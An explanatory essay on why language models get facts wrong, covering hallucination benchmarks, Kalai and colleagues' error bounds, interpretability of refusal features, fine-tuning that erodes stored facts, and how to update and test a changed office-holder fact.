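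Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model, describes a similar test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page summarising the card, gives results on difficult questions without web search. Mythos Preview answered 60.1 per cent correctly and was unsure about 12.9 per cent, which leaves 27 per cent wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41 per cent correctly.

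Models can do much worse in specialised subjects. *KrishokChat* (2026) tested models on farming questions in Bengali without giving them any source text. The best, a Gemini 2.5 model, recommended a correct treatment in 43.6 per cent of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 12.4 per cent. On general farming questions, two larger models, with 26 billion and about 120 billion parameters, scored below Llama. That score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so long answers may have lowered it. Bengali is also less common in training text, so the test can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the language.

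A model can answer a question wrongly even when the fact was in its training text. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test in which models answer without search and Wikipedia supports every correct answer. The models had therefore probably read the facts, but the test's designers still found questions that challenged them.

The two readings differ on whether a model can use the rare facts it has stored as freely as the common ones. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro had trouble recalling encoded facts from obscure articles, which fits the statistical-coordination reading better. This is weak evidence, though, because a model could pass their test for encoding just by continuing familiar text.

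### Why models guess

When a model lacks a fact, it sometimes writes a plausible false statement, which researchers call a hallucination, instead of "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues explain them by way of an easier task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements to judge come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can do this task by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They prove that

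rate of written errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones. It may then misjudge nearly half of the statements about such people, in which case the formula implies that nearly everything it writes about their birthdays will be wrong.

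The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training text that the model gives a probability above the cut-off and the share of the model's own writing that meets the same condition. If the two shares differ, the model could predict text better by scaling those probabilities up or down, so ordinary training tends to remove the difference. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict its training text poorly.

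The number of facts that appear only once gives an estimate of how often a model will guess. Suppose the training text states birthdays N times, and a share s of these statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million statements, an s of 20 per cent and no miscalibration, the error rate is at least about 18 per cent.

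The proof builds on a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. *Innovation* (2026) states that a calibrated model's error rate roughly equals the total probability of facts missing from the training text. This does not imply that models get wrong the facts they have seen only once, because a model that had perfectly memorised every birthday it read would still reach this rate by guessing at the others.

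The argument therefore doesn't favor either reading, since it would apply just as well to a database that filled its blanks with plausible guesses. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the bound and found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once. If a model gives a wrong answer about Marie Curie's discoveries, the cause must be something else, such as poor storage, failed recall or mistakes in the training text.

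Further training could teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model never loses by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect to gain

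p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points by answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

### Familiar names and missing facts

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found part of the mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer some questions. They studied the model's features, internal states that each respond to a particular kind of content. One group, the "can't answer" features, is active by default when a user asks a question and makes the model more likely to start with an apology. If the question is about a subject familiar to the model, other features suppress this group. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

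The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they activated the features for known answers during the question about Batkin, the model's answer was a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, its answer sometimes expressed doubt.

A familiar name can stop the model from refusing to answer even if it lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the features for known subjects were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when researchers substantially suppressed them. The researchers describe this mechanism as only part of the explanation. Many of their interventions worked only at very high strengths, and activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to cause a refusal.

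The Karpathy case fits the statistical-coordination reading's prediction that confidence follows familiarity. But the case concerns how the model decides whether to answer, and a model with a stable record of every fact could make the same mistake if it relied on how familiar the name was instead of checking the record. Models do contain some information about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy.

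Current scores suggest that how much a model can recall and how readily it guesses are largely separate. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score that adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals. Fable 5.1's net score of 46 and accuracy of 68 per cent imply that it answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one rather than refusing about 69 per cent of the time. That rate was 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon has the highest net score of any model, 54, although the figures imply that it answered only about 59 per cent of the questions correctly.

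### When new facts damage old ones

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can test how errors spread. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first measured which facts Google's PaLM 2-S could already give correctly. They asked each question ten times, with a different set of four examples before it each time. On each run they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They called a fact highly known if the most likely answer was right on every run, and unknown if no answer was right on any run.

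They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. A simple formula accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in its accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each as a share of all the training examples. Suppose half of the examples are unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score 40.6 per cent, and one that has learned everything should score 36.4 per cent.

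The loss was much larger for highly known facts, the ones the model had recalled best. After long training on unknown facts alone, it answered 55.8 per cent of questions about highly known facts correctly, compared with 98.4 per cent after equally long training on highly known facts. Stopping early largely prevented the damage, because the model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. But it had learned few of the new facts by then, so stopping early doesn't help developers who want to add them.

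Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, counted as a hallucination any wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on such questions peaked at 93 per cent and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left out the new facts.

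One possible explanation is that training on new facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it has stored the relevant fact. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on facts it had learned earlier fell by 39 points, while with identifiers it never fell by more than 4 points.

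They also made names that were partly identifiers. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the average similarity between the hidden states for invented and real cities rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71. Kohonen's memory explains the pattern. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score for Greece after "Milan" in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the risk of forgetting a fact rises as this ratio falls:

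m / (η √(S/d))

Here m is the right answer's lead over the next-best answer, η is the size of the training steps, S is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the new keys, and d is the number of dimensions. By this estimate, the model first loses facts with a small lead, which probably include many rare ones.

The experiment is good evidence that similar names cause the loss. Lack of space is an unlikely cause unless the model was already almost full. With about 200 countries to choose from, the answers for a million places contain less than 8 million bits, while 1.5 billion weights could hold about 3 billion bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate. A habit of guessing can't explain the loss, because training on facts about identifiers should have produced the same habit. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts the model had learned, so it may still have become more likely to guess about facts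 it had never learned.

The damage spread to places with similar names, whether or not the new facts were relevant to them. This matches the statistical-coordination reading, but Kaplan and colleagues explain it by treating each fact as a separate entry in an associative memory. Both readings make the same prediction about similar keys, so the result supports that prediction more than it supports either reading.

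Their most effective remedy was self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. (In O'Neill and colleagues' distillation, the copy could see the new fact.) Self-distillation cut the loss from 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Training only the attention weights also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1 per cent of the new ones. On a general set of instructions and answers, self-distillation cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

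### What search adds

A model with access to search makes far fewer errors on simple factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports nearly perfect scores on its own test when models can use tools, and therefore recommends the test only for measuring what models recall without tools. Search puts text containing the answer into the prompt without changing the weights, so a higher score shows that the model found the text and read it correctly.

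*NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models whose training text is public, with and without a passage in the prompt. The passages came from that training text, so the models had already had a chance to learn them. Adding the passage still multiplied accuracy on one set of questions by 2.4 in the smallest model and by 1.9 in the largest. On another set, it multiplied accuracy by 4.4 and 2.6, respectively.

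*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tried to keep facts out of the weights by training models on anonymised text. Without a source, one such model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3.9 per cent of LAMA's questions correctly, compared with 34.7 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. Yet when given a source text, the models trained on anonymised text judged their own reliability better than ordinary models did, with a calibration error of 0.091 compared with 0.128. A model can therefore be useful with search while storing almost no facts.

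Stored knowledge can still help a model search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP that clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

### When an office changes hands

Suppose a country's finance minister, Adler, resigned after a model's training data ended, and Brandt took over. The training data mentions "finance minister Adler" thousands of times, and nothing in the model's weights marks the fact as out of date. When asked who the finance minister is, the model will probably answer "Adler" confidently. On either reading, its storage has worked as it should, because the fact was true when the model learned it.

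It is still true that Adler was the finance minister before the handover, so the update has to keep that fact and connect it with the right dates. An edit that only makes "Brandt" the answer to "The finance minister is" doesn't do this.

Editing looks most promising under the stable-representation reading, because changing the one internal state that records who holds the office should correct every answer that depends on it. But ROME would store the change under a single name, such as the country's, and a question about Brandt wouldn't produce the key that retrieves it. The edits to politicians' positions also suggest that the change would damage other facts stored under the same name.

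The statistical-coordination reading is a reason to retrain on many different documents, such as news of the handover, dated articles about Adler, sentences that begin with Brandt, and passages in which the change has consequences. The experiments with implanted facts show that such training can change how a model answers a wide range of questions. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that facts about people and offices with similar names, such as other countries' finance ministers, are most at risk.

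Self-distillation may protect those facts, but it could interfere with the update. Kaplan and colleagues taught their models new facts, whereas this model already has an answer. A penalty for moving away from its earlier predictions would pull it back towards "Adler". The developer would probably have to apply the penalty only to other questions.

Both readings support retrieval for a fact that changes every few years. In Ren and colleagues' tests with simple facts, supplying new facts in the prompt worked better than every method of editing weights. A document can also include dates and a source, and the next change of office-holder requires only a new document. But a model confident in "Adler" may answer without searching, so the developer should require a search for every question about a current office-holder.

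The model also has to answer from the document when the document contradicts the stored answer. In Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the unedited Llama usually did so, but not always.

Whichever method the developer uses, several kinds of question should come before any reliance on the result.

| Test | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or language | Who runs the finance ministry? | The update works only near its original wording |
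| Reverse question | What office does Brandt hold? | The model learned the fact in one direction |
| Old and new answers together | Is the minister Adler or Brandt? | The old answer still competes |
| Date | Who was minister before the handover? | The update overwrote a true fact |
| Consequence | Which party does the finance minister belong to? | Related facts did not change |
| Same people and country | Where was Adler born? What is the country's capital? | The update damaged facts under the same name |
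| Similar facts | Who is the finance minister next door? | The update spread to similar keys |
| Reasoning first | Explain who is minister, then answer | Other knowledge brings back the old answer |

The readings differ on how many of these tests are enough. If all the answers depend on one stable state, success on a few very different questions is good evidence that the model will also answer the rest correctly. If they depend on separate associations, each kind of question needs its own test. Elhelo and colleagues found that facts often failed to carry over from one task to another when they were expected to, so it is safer to test each kind separately.

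If a model's true failure rate is f, its chance of answering n independent questions correctly in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/n, so 300 correct answers in a row are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Three hundred slight rewordings of one question would be much weaker evidence, because the model is likely to get them right or wrong together. The developer should also ask the model the same questions before the update, to see which failures are new, and again after any further training.
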